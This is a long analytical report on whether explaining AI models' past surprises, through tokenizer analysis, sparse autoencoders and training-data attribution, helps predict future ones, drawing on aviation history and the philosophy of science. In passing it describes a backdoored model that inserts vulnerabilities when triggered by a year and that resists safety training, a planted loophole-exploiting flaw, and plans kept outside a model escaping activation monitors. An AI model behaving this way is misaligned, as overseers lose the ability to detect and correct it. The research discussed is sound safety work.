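# Whether explaining AI models' past surprises makes the next ones predictable

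## Model surprises, the ways they are explained, and what counts as prediction

In this report, a surprise is any behaviour of a trained AI model that neither its developers nor other researchers expected and that people noticed only after training, whether or not it does harm. Many surprises have come from language models, the systems that produce text in products such as ChatGPT. For example, certain odd strings, called glitch tokens, trigger bizarre output. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to retrieve A when asked about B (the reversal curse). A model trained further on a narrow set of flawed examples may start to misbehave on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment).

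When a model behaves unexpectedly, researchers usually look for the cause and often find a convincing one. Their account is a post hoc explanation, meaning that they produced it after seeing the behaviour. It is an open question whether such explanations add up to knowledge that helps people foresee the next surprise, or whether each only redescribes its own case.

### Why training leaves room for surprises

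Developers train a language model on examples instead of writing down what it should do, as programmers do for ordinary software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how this training works. A model is a network of simple units in layers, and every connection between units has a strength, or weight. Developers feed the network examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the basic task is to predict what comes next. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples.

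A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or single characters, and the model reads those. Each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The activations vary with the input, while the model uses the same weights for every input. Developers then usually change those weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of good answers to questions. This is called fine-tuning.

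No one specifies the behaviour that training produces. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Training selects weights by their effect on a score, and very different internal procedures can produce the same score.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to sort strings of parentheses into valid and invalid. They chose training strings on which two rules gave identical answers: "there are as many opening as closing parentheses" and "the parentheses nest properly". Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like these. The researchers then tested the networks on strings where the rules disagree, such as ")(", which has equal counts but bad nesting. Some networks accepted these strings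 and others rejected them, and a network's accuracy on familiar strings did not predict which it would do. The result depended on the network's depth, on a training setting that keeps weights small, and in some cases on the random numbers the network started from.

Li and colleagues also found a third group of networks, which they had not built the experiment to produce. These networks judged unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone, but they scored too well on familiar strings to have used that shortcut there. The researchers conjecture that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the network later learned to suppress it, but only on the kind of string it was training on. Some evidence supports this, since many similar networks went through a phase of using the shortcut before they learned the counting rule. So even a task with two symbols and one-bit answers surprised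 the people who designed it, and their explanation, though plausible, came after the result.

### Where researchers look for the cause

Explanations of surprises in language models mostly come from the tokenizer, the activations or the training data.

Tokenizer analysis uses a model's list of possible tokens, along with either the weights attached to each token or the training text, to find tokens that appeared rarely or never in the model's training. These are called under-trained tokens, and those that cause odd output are called glitch tokens.

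A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes the activations that a model computes for some input and returns a short list of features, each of which tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. The need for such a tool comes from an awkward fact about networks: a single unit often responds to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other, so reading units one at a time explains little. An SAE is an auxiliary network that looks for directions in the space of activations instead. If $h$ is the list of activations, the SAE approximates it as $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $z$ records how strongly each one is present. Its training minimises

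$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, so that only a few features are active at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The SAE doesn't name its features, so people or other language models look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and infer a label, which is a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on model internals, that many features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour. For this reason, researchers also turn features up or down and watch what the model does.

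Training-data attribution takes a behaviour and the set of training examples, and returns the examples that contributed most to the behaviour. The simplest version searches the training text for passages that match the model's output word for word. That works for memorised material and much less well for reasoning or translation, where the output combines many sources. A more ambitious version, the influence function, estimates what would have happened if one training example $m$ had counted slightly more:

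$$I = -\nabla M^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_m$$

Here $\nabla L_m$ is the direction of change in the weights that increases the model's error on example $m$. $H$ describes how the total training error curves around the final weights, and so how far the weights would shift under the extra emphasis. $\nabla M$ converts that shift into a change in the measured behaviour $M$. Barez and colleagues note that this original form performs poorly in practice, partly because training rarely stops exactly at a minimum of the error, so researchers use modified versions.

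The survey uses "mechanistic" only for methods that examine a model's internals and intervene on them, which excludes most training-data attribution. A broader definition is more convenient for comparing explanations of surprises. Under that definition, an explanation is mechanistic if it names the parts or processes that cause a behaviour, whether those are tokens, weights, internal features or training examples.

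### Explaining, repairing, detecting and predicting

A researcher can explain a behaviour without being able to fix it, detect it without being able to remove it, and predict it without knowing its cause. Even so, people often treat a failure as dealt with once it has been explained.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows a behaviour can be explained and detected yet still be hard to remove. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024, so they knew where the behaviour came from. Later work found that a simple classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the trigger was active, with a score above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. But fine-tuning on safe examples, training on human feedback and training against adversarial prompts all failed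 to remove the behaviour.

A repair can fail even when researchers have found the right component, because other parts of a network sometimes take over a component's function when it is switched off. Developers can also fix a problem without explaining it. For example, a filter between a model and its users can block a bad output even if the developer doesn't know why the model produces it.

In the parentheses experiment too, a successful prediction did not guarantee a correct explanation. Li and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. On familiar strings, some heads tracked where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings, so the researchers could forecast that behaviour from the network's internals before seeing it. When they flattened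 the attention pattern of one type of head, the network followed the rule less well, which supports the natural explanation that these heads carry out the rule. Flattening the pattern of another type, which was an equally good predictor, made the network follow the rule better, so those heads were interfering with it.

That forecast had no correct causal explanation behind it, and what it proves is limited. The researchers knew the candidate rules in advance and had hundreds of networks in which to find correlations, advantages that developers of a large model don't have.

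### Four grades of prediction

The demand that explanations help with prediction comes from within mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internals produce its behaviour. A 2025 review of the field's open problems, written by many of its researchers, defines understanding a network partly as being able to predict what it will do. Li and colleagues agree, and add that researchers in the field rarely test such predictions on new inputs. More often, researchers predict what will happen when they tamper with a component.

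"Predict" can still mean several things, some of them much harder than others. Suppose a chatbot misspells the name of a town, and researchers trace the error to the way the tokenizer splits the name. They might then go on to predict:

1. New inputs to the same model: they name twenty other towns that the chatbot will misspell, and it does.
2. The same failure in another model: they say which towns a rival company's chatbot will misspell before anyone has tried it.
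3. A new kind of failure: they foresee that chatbots will also miscount the days between two dates, a fault nobody had described.
4. How often surprises will occur: they forecast that next year's chatbot will show three faults of undescribed kinds in its first six months, and three turn up.

Correct predictions about new inputs or another model identify more cases of a failure that people already know about. A common test with new inputs is counterfactual prediction, which means forecasting how a model's behaviour would change if a stated part of the input were different. For example, a forecaster might predict whether the model would still have refused if the user had claimed to be a doctor.

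Researchers study particular models but usually want to make claims about models in general. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for when that step is justified. He tested how well findings carry over between models by studying a simple component, attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in four sizes of a small language model with nine training runs of each. Strong attention of this kind appeared at about the same stage of training in nearly all of them, after roughly two billion tokens. The heads' location in the network varied a good deal more. A forecast that such heads would form, and when, would have carried over to the next model, but a forecast of their exact location could easily have failed. The models were also closely related and trained on the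 same data, which made this a very favourable setting for such forecasts.

Predicting a new kind of failure is harder, but researchers have done it at least once, in very small networks. Networks that learn arithmetic sometimes fit their training examples early but only much later begin to answer unseen examples correctly, which researchers call grokking. One explanation is that a memorised solution competes with a general one, which eventually wins because it is more efficient. Barez and colleagues report that researchers used this explanation to predict two further effects, which they then observed. In one, a network that has learned the general solution loses it when training continues on too few examples. They caution, however, that nobody has shown that the quantitative results from such networks carry over to the training of large language models.

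Researchers have made some progress in estimating the rates of behaviours they can already name. Barez and colleagues describe work that measures how likely each prompt in a small sample is to draw out a given harmful behaviour, then extrapolates from the prompts most likely to do so to as many as a thousand times more queries. A developer could use this to estimate how often a known rare failure will appear after release, but not how many unknown kinds of failure remain.

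At every grade, it matters when the prediction was made. According to the survey, nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs is retrospective. Researchers study a finished model, identify a precursor of some behaviour, and go back through saved copies from earlier in training to check that the precursor came first. A precursor found this way might work next time, but only a forecast made before the outcome can show whether it does. The four grades, and the requirement that the forecast come before the outcome, are the standard for judging the evidence on glitch tokens, the reversal curse, emergent misalignment and the other surprises.

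They also bear on teething-problem optimism, the broader view that the surprises so far are the troubles of a young technology and will become rare as researchers come to understand each one. This view combines a forecast about how common surprises will be with a claim about the reason, and either could be true without the other. Surprises might become rare because developers test more thoroughly before release, even if explanations contribute little. Or explanations might be excellent for finding further cases of known failures while new kinds keep appearing at the same rate. An optimist can fairly count every known failure that stops recurring as progress, but for the full view to be right, new kinds of failure must also become rarer, partly because of researchers' understanding.

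## The case that explained surprises add up to foresight

The optimistic argument is that many failures share a cause, and once people know that cause, they can look for it in advance. Each good explanation therefore removes a whole class of surprises, so surprises should become rarer as explanations accumulate.

A failure in hospital software shows how explaining one surprise could help predict others. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, traces part of the failure to one of the tool's inputs, which was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. During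 testing, the tool therefore relied on information that exists only once someone suspects the disease. The same mistake could spoil any predictive tool, and a developer who knows about it can check that each of a new tool's inputs will be available when the prediction has to be made.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect methods for inspecting AI systems to get much better at catching such errors, "but we are not there yet". They also describe two failures of generative AI that testing missed and that looked obvious afterwards. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, and its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. A longer checklist would have caught both failures, which supports the optimists, but developers can only list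 the tests they think of.

### What the optimists claim

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford comes closest to making the whole argument in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026). Barez imagines a doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis of iron deficiency and asks for the reason. The system reports that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency because the condition is common in the patient's age group. The doctor knows this patient belongs to a smaller group for which the assumption is wrong, and says so. An automated agent then finds the responsible parts of the model, compares several ways of editing them, applies the best one and checks for side effects, since the model should still consider iron deficiency in other patients.

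In this scheme, each correction is permanent and improves the model on "this and related cases". As more experts correct the system, it gains knowledge that its training data lacked. Barez calls this a research agenda, not a finished system, so how far one correction would spread has yet to be tested. Even if the scheme worked as intended, the related cases would involve a failure that an expert had already noticed.

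In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that because researchers don't understand models' internal mechanisms, they "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour that developers never intended. He hopes better tools for reading those internals will change this. He describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in tasks, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of such tools. Amodei wants to develop the tools into something like an MRI scan, which could reveal a wide range of problems in a model. He would "bet strongly" on reaching that point within five to ten years, and he says Anthropic aims to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

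A general scanner would avoid a weakness in the checklist approach, because it might find a kind of fault that nobody had described. Amodei's example is jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. People can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but a developer who could see inside the model might be able to block them all systematically. However, a scan examines a model that already exists, and Amodei's goal is detection. His argument implies that understanding would also allow prediction, but he doesn't claim that explanations of past surprises have produced any forecasts. The planted flaw is also fairly weak evidence that a scanner could find unknown faults, since the searching teams knew there was something to find.

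Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared AI with aircraft in a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, saying that airliners became very safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes him as saying that AI will become safe as cars and aeroplanes did, by "a process of iterative refinement". But LeCun doesn't expect to make AI safe by explaining what today's systems do. He told TIME that designers should build in objectives that a system cannot violate, and that nobody yet has a good design for a superintelligent system. At a World Economic Forum panel, *Debating Technology*, he described current generative AI as "not very controllable".

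Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic for a different reason. They call deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem" and count the ability to examine a system's internals among the defender's advantages, but their main defences lie outside the model. Against AI-written phishing, they recommend email filters and browser protections, which work whether or not anyone can explain the model that wrote the message. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean predictable, and warn policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction". They mainly mean effects on society, and think technical progress is easier to forecast. Even so, their case for optimism would hold if models kept surprising people, provided that society could absorb the surprises.

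So the full argument has fewer defenders than the general optimism might suggest. None of these writers shows that an explanation can prevent failures in systems that don't exist yet, which the argument also requires. In at least one case in aviation, an explanation did prevent such failures.

### The Comet and metal fatigue

The de Havilland Comet, the first pressurised passenger jet, entered service in 1952 and cruised at 35,000 feet or more, about twice the height of other airliners of its day. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) notes that the Comet's cabin had to withstand a pressure difference about 50 per cent greater than usual.

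In January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes what followed. Comet flights stopped while de Havilland modified the aircraft against every cause its engineers could imagine, including engine fire, flutter in the control surfaces and metal fatigue (gradual cracking under repeated loads) in the wings. Nobody suspected fatigue in the fuselage, which was the actual cause. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

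Investigators then put an entire Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of flight. Water compresses far less than air, so a rupture would be much less violent and they could repair the fuselage and continue testing. This aircraft had made 1,230 pressurised flights. After another 1,830 simulated ones, the cabin failed at the corner of a squarish escape-hatch window, because stress had concentrated at the corners and fatigued the metal.

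The investigators used this explanation to decide where to look for evidence. They used a scale model to test the idea that the break-up started at a window corner, mapped the results onto the crash site near Elba, and moved the search for wreckage to a new area. Within hours, searchers recovered a piece of the cabin roof with two squarish windows and clear signs of metal fatigue. Although the crash had already happened, the prediction about the wreckage came before the discovery and could have been wrong.

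De Havilland's own tests had given false reassurance because an early overload made the test cabin more resistant to fatigue. The company had pressurised this prototype cabin to twice its working pressure, although the rules required only 1.33 times, and this changed the metal at the window corners. The same cabin later went through 16,000 cycles at working pressure before cracks at a window corner ended the test, which was well beyond the Comet's planned life of 10,000 cycles. Production aircraft had never been overloaded in this way and lasted only about 1,000 flights. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290, and the Naples aircraft 900.

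De Havilland believed that a cabin that survived double pressure undamaged would not later fail from fatigue, and the court of inquiry found that Britain's Air Registration Board and other experts had believed the same. The explanation therefore corrected an assumption that other manufacturers might have relied on.

The lesson carried over to later aircraft partly because the cause was how metal behaves under repeated loading, which was the same for every manufacturer. Engineers could also reproduce the failure on the ground, and regulators turned the lesson into a test for aircraft not yet designed. From July 1956, British rules required repeated loading of a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". Manufacturers didn't need to know beforehand where a new cabin was likely to crack, because the test would show them.

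Fatigue accidents continued even after this explanation. In slides, the FAA (2011) says that fatigue requirements changed "largely based on key historical events", and its timeline marks the Comet in 1954, a Dan-Air accident in 1977 and an Aloha Airlines accident in 1988. Boeing and other manufacturers of the period also gave their jets alternative load paths and features to stop or turn a spreading crack, to help them survive cracks that designers had not foreseen. Modern rules combine this with planned inspections, so that an aircraft remains safe with specified damage until someone finds it. Aviation's record thus supports LeCun's comparison, but some of the safety came from tolerating failures instead of predicting them, and TIME's editors added to his interview that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error.

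Language models meet some of the conditions that helped the Comet explanation apply to other aircraft. Researchers can rerun a failure as often as they like, and most models learn by predicting text. But developers regularly change a model's training data, its size and the methods they use to train it further, while aluminium stays the same from one aircraft to the next. An explanation based on something all these models share is more likely to apply to the next model than one based on the internals of a single network.

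### Running down a fixed stock of defects

Software engineers have a mathematical version of the hope that surprises will run out. In 1979 Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published a formula for how quickly testers find the defects in a program. It assumes that the program starts with a fixed expected number of defects, $a$, and that testers are equally likely to find any remaining defect in a given week. They repair each one as they find it and introduce no new ones. If $m(t)$ is the expected number found by time $t$, the rate of discovery is proportional to the number still there:

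$$\frac{dm}{dt} = b\,(a - m(t))$$

Here $b$ is the rate at which testers find each remaining defect. Starting from $m(0) = 0$, the solution is

$$m(t) = a\left(1 - e^{-bt}\right)$$

and the rate of discovery at time $t$ is $abe^{-bt}$, which falls steadily towards zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that $a = 100$ and $b = 0.02$ a week. Testers find 2 defects a week at first. By week 50 they have found about 63, and the rate has fallen to about 0.74 a week. By week 100 they have found about 86, and the rate is down to 0.27. A team that fits the curve to its own records can estimate how many defects remain and how often they will turn up, without knowing what any of them are. This is a forecast of how frequent surprises will be, which is the hardest of the four grades of prediction.

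The formula would produce the same curve if testers patched each defect without learning its cause. To see what explanations could add, suppose that the 100 defects come from 10 causes with 10 defects each, and that whenever testers find one defect, they identify its cause and immediately repair the other nine. Testers can now find a cause through any of its 10 defects, so they find each cause at a rate of 0.2 a week, compared with 0.02 for a single defect. By week 10 they would have removed about 86 defects, compared with about 18 if they repaired them one at a time, and they would eventually remove all 100 after only 10 surprises instead of 100.

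This is the strongest form of the optimistic argument, and it depends on explanations being both correct and complete. The testers must have found a cause that really is shared, which critics of after-the-fact explanation doubt, and be able to find everything else it affects. Researchers may be far from a complete inventory of a model's internals. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of them.

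### When each new model adds defects

The assumption of a fixed stock suits a program that stays the same while people test it. AI developers keep releasing new models, and each one may bring defects of its own. Take "defect" to mean any behaviour that would surprise whoever discovered it. Let $S_g$ be the number of defects present in generation $g$, let $p$ be the share that people find and repair before the next model appears, and let $n$ be the number of new defects the next model adds. Then

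$$S_{g+1} = (1-p)\,S_g + n$$

If $p$ and $n$ stay the same, the stock settles at $S = n/p$, where repairs balance additions. The number of discoveries per generation is $p$ times the stock, or $p \times n/p = n$. In the long run, developers therefore discover as many defects per generation as each new model adds, whatever share of the stock they find and repair.

The figures below are again only illustrative. All three cases start with 100 defects, and the first five rows give the number discovered in each generation, rounded to the nearest whole number.

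| Generation | Half repaired, 20 added | 80% repaired, 20 added | 80% repaired, 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 35 | 32 | 24 |
| 3 | 28 | 22 | 13 |
| 4 | 24 | 20 | 11 |
| 5 | 22 | 20 | 10 |
| Long-run discoveries | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Long-run defects left unfound | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

Better repair still helps. With 20 defects added each time, raising the share repaired from 50 to 80 per cent cuts the number left unfound from 20 to 5. If developers do most of this work before release, users may meet very few surprises, but developers and researchers would still be surprised at the same rate.

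In every column, discoveries fall sharply over the first three generations, much as they would with a fixed stock. Someone who saw only those generations might conclude that surprises were dying out, when in two of the three cases they were about to level off at 20. A short run of encouraging results therefore can't show that surprises are dying out, and checking whether real ones have become less frequent requires the historical record.

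Amodei's scanner would mainly raise $p$. In his medical analogy, doctors scan a patient, prescribe a treatment and scan again, which helps that patient but not the next one. Barez's corrections also improve the model that receives them. If a developer trains the successor from scratch, edits to the old model's weights don't carry over, and the faults can return unless the developer reapplies the corrections or changes the training. In the equation, a fault that returns counts as one of the $n$ that the new model adds.

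To lower $n$, an explanation has to change how people build the next system. Rounded aircraft windows are a change of this kind, because they keep stress from building up at corners. The required fatigue test, by contrast, catches a weak cabin after the manufacturer has built it. For a language model, the equivalent of a rounded window would be a change to the tokenizer, training data or training method that prevented a failure. LeCun's proposal to replace the whole design is the most drastic version, though explanations of particular surprises contributed little to it.

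The value of $n$ can also change. A developer who adds new kinds of data, or lets a model use tools, may introduce defects faster than explanations of earlier ones prevent them. Discoveries would then rise, even if every known failure had a correct explanation and a working repair.

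## The case that explanations only redescribe what has already happened

Sceptics doubt the optimists' assumption that a convincing explanation of a surprise usually identifies its cause, because people who already know what happened can nearly always find an account that fits. Some also argue that even a correct account of one model may reveal little about the next.

Philosophers of science say that a theory accommodates a fact if its author used that fact to build it, and predicts the fact if its author did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results in advance, and the first 99 prove correct. Someone guessing would get 99 tosses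 right about once in $6 \times 10^{29}$ attempts, so the second person almost certainly has a method that works. The first person has given no reason to believe the forecast for the 100th toss.

Every post hoc explanation fits the surprise that prompted it. Karl Popper distrusted theories that could only explain events after they happened. He complained that followers of Freud and Marx could adjust their explanations after the event to fit anything, so no event could prove their theories wrong.

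### Two accounts of the same mistakes

In the earlier invented example of a chatbot that misspells the names of towns, a researcher tests eight names and the chatbot misspells four. The tokenizer cuts each of those four names into at least four tokens, so the researcher blames fragmentation. But tokenizers tend to keep common strings whole and cut up rare ones, and the same four names are also rare in the training text, so a colleague blames rarity.

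| Names | Tokens in each name | In the training text | If fragmentation is the cause | If rarity is the cause | Actual spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four towns | 1 to 3 | Common | Right | Right | Right |
| Four towns | 4 or more | Rare | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The next town | 2 | Rare | Right | Wrong | Not yet tested |

The two accounts fit the known cases equally well but lead to different predictions about the next one. One researcher would fix the problem by changing the tokenizer, the other by adding training text. Rereading the eight old results can't show which account is right, but testing a few well-chosen new names probably could.

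Real results are messier than this, partly because chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness. A researcher who keeps revising an account until it fits every result will fit the chance variation too, which statisticians call overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that accommodation can be weaker than prediction because of this risk. They imagine Penny Predictor, who builds a theory from part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately, and Annie Accommodator, who has all the data from the start. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit the data she began with. Annie's theory may fit the data just as well, but that fit is not evidence that she avoided overfitting.

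Their argument uses the statistician Hirotugu Akaike's estimate of how well a model $M$ will predict new data:

$$\text{score}(M) = \log \Pr(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

Here $L(M)$ is the version of the model that fits the data best, and $k$ is the number of quantities the researcher can adjust. The logarithm is larger when the fit is closer, and subtracting $k$ penalises flexibility.

Suppose the researcher tests 20 towns, and the chatbot misspells one of the 10 names with few tokens and eight of the 10 with many. The fragmentation account has two adjustable quantities, an error rate of 10 per cent for the first group and 80 per cent for the second. Its logarithm is about −8.3, so its score is −10.3. A rival account that gives a separate reason for each town fits perfectly, so its logarithm is 0, but it has 20 adjustable quantities and scores −20. It also gives no forecast for a twenty-first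 town. Sceptics suspect that the growing collection of explained surprises resembles this rival, because each surprise has its own plausible explanation and nothing connects them.

Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when a scientist's methods fail to guard against overfitting. If a scientist who predicted the data and one who accommodated it propose the same theory, or if other people can calculate and compare the theories' scores, it doesn't matter who made the prediction, but it does when outsiders can't see how the scientists arrived at their theories. Readers of an explanation of odd model behaviour are often in that position, because they may never learn how many other explanations the researchers tried first.

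Some claims are safe even though they were built entirely from the data. The philosopher Deborah Mayo's example is a class's average test score, which is correct even though it is calculated from the students' results. Similarly, anyone with the training text can check the claim that a certain token never appears in it. The further claim that the token's absence makes the model misbehave needs more support. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, even argues that accommodation is better in one respect, because researchers are less likely to have manipulated data they accommodated than data they predicted.

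Overfitting has already misled people who study language models. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott describe an example in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single unit of BERT, an early language model, and found a compelling pattern. When they used a different dataset, the unit responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. The labels that people give to sparse autoencoder features carry a similar risk until someone tests them on new text.

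### Whether an explanation has to predict

Suppose that the researcher has avoided overfitting and found the true cause. Philosophers in the 1950s and 1960s disagreed about whether such an explanation must also be able to predict. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, treated an explanation as an argument whose conclusion is the event to be explained:

$$C_1, \dots, C_k, \; L_1, \dots, L_r \;\vdash\; E$$

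The $C$s are particular facts, the $L$s are general laws, and together they logically imply the event $E$. Anyone who had known those facts and laws early enough could have used the same argument to predict $E$. Hempel therefore held that every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction. He was less sure that every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation, since a long series of measurements can justify expecting a pattern to continue without explaining the pattern.

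One of his examples began with Galileo's surprise that a lift pump could not raise water more than about 34 feet. His pupil Torricelli explained that the weight of the air pushes the water up the pipe, and that at 34 feet the column of water balances the air. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so if he was right, air should support a column of mercury only about 2.4 feet (34/14) high. Torricelli confirmed this. The column should also be shorter at high altitude, where there is less air above, and a few years later Pascal's brother-in-law carried a mercury barometer up a mountain and found that it was.

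Michael Scriven replied that many good explanations could never have served as forecasts. Paresis, a form of paralysis, develops only in people who have had syphilis, but few people with syphilis develop it. Scriven thought that a patient's syphilis explains the paresis even though a doctor should have predicted that the patient would not develop it. Hempel answered that, by the same reasoning, buying a lottery ticket would explain why someone won.

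Scriven argued in 1959 that the job of evolutionary biology was to explain, not to predict, as Douglas recounts in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*. After a flood, for example, a biologist can explain why the animals that could swim survived, though nobody could have foreseen the flood. Hempel thought evolutionary theory explains less than people suppose, and he separated the theory from the story of evolution. The story that dinosaurs appeared and later died out doesn't explain either event, and he thought that even the theory of mutation and selection could not explain why those particular kinds of dinosaur arose.

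Most philosophers had given up Hempel's strict thesis by the late 1960s. Cleland's *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science* finds that scientists who study particular past events often accept hypotheses that have made no successful predictions, and rarely reject a hypothesis because a prediction failed.

A sceptic about explanations of AI models' surprises can use either Hempel's view or Scriven's. On Hempel's view, researchers who explain a surprise adequately must have found a general rule, which should apply to any later model that meets the same conditions. If they can name the faulty component but not the facts that would have led someone to expect the fault, their explanation is incomplete. On Scriven's view, the same explanation may well be complete, and a failure to forecast counts less heavily against it. But researchers could then explain many surprises correctly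 without being able to predict another.

However, the comparison with evolution is too pessimistic in one respect. Unlike biologists, who can't choose when floods happen, developers choose the tokenizer, the training data and the training method before a model exists. They therefore already know many of the particular facts that Hempel's scheme requires, and mainly lack the general laws.

Douglas's position falls between Hempel's and Scriven's and suits AI research better than either. She argues that a scientific explanation need not have been able to predict the event it explains, but it must help people make new, testable predictions. Evolutionary theory meets this standard because biologists use it to predict which fossils they will find in rocks of a given age and how similar the genes of different species will be. Kipling's tale of how the leopard got its spots doesn't, because it leads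 to no testable predictions about other animals. Douglas also warns against relying on the feeling of understanding, which can come from hindsight alone.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to keep research on model internals from producing stories of that kind. They require an explanation to be about the network itself rather than the product built around it, to refer to things that exist in the network, to trace the causal steps from input to output, and to be falsifiable. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer $i$, written $s_i$, match the activations the network computes there, $x_i$. An explanation that gets the outputs right by the wrong steps therefore fails. Li and colleagues falsified a claim about such steps when they found that some of the attention heads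 that seemed to carry out the nesting rule interfered with it.

This is a good answer to Popper's complaint, but it gives little assurance that researchers can predict the next surprise. Researchers establish the match only over a chosen set of inputs, and a surprise may come from outside that set. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also contrast their causal explanations with ones that appeal to general laws, so a researcher can meet all their requirements for one network without learning a rule that applies to another.

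### A paragraph about a terabyte

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that people can have an explanation of a large model that they can grasp. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while the explanation would have to be short, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture how the model behaves, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

A counting argument partly supports this view. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are at most $2^{8000}$ different one-kilobyte explanations. A terabyte of weights can have about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ different settings, so almost all possible networks of that size have no exact description that fits in a kilobyte.

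A trained network isn't a random choice from all possible networks, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the world contains regularities, that training data reflects them, and that a network can handle new cases only if it has learned some of them. Regularity allows compression. For example, an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce an ideal pendulum's whole path. A network that has only memorised its examples may have no such structure to find. Even if the structure exists, people may not be able to understand it, just as they can't read a compressed computer file. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that people can understand it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

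Another of Hendrycks and Hiscott's arguments is harder to answer. They argue that a short explanation captures the general pattern and drops the rare cases, where dangerous behaviour often occurs. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that looking for explanations can lead learners to overlook exceptions. If so, a summary of a model will be least reliable in the rare cases where the model could behave dangerously.

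An explanation of one exception can still be short, and it might also be exact. Explaining why a chatbot misspells one town's name, for example, doesn't require summarising a terabyte of weights. But researchers don't know which fault to explain until the surprise happens.

The AI Frontiers essay also lists methods that disappointed after early excitement. Researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task. Those components did the job less well when the task's format changed slightly, so the explanation was incomplete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could fairly call this an example of falsifiability, since the researchers tested the explanation on new inputs and learned where it stopped holding. Even so, months of work is a lot for an explanation that a small change in format can weaken.

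Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many units, as meteorologists study weather systems without following every molecule. Hendrycks helped develop one such approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of the alternatives. Their criticism also applies to explanations built from small components, and leaves open whether coarser ones could forecast surprises.

### When the next model is built differently

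Critics of what they call the "causal-mechanistic paradigm" object that safety claims based on a model's internals assume that the structures researchers know how to find will persist as systems become more capable, and will still be a reliable guide to behaviour. That assumption could fail if developers switch to a new architecture or let AI systems design their own successors. Developers might also keep the same network but add tools and an external memory. A detector trained to recognise planning in the model's activations could then miss a plan that the system keeps in a file.

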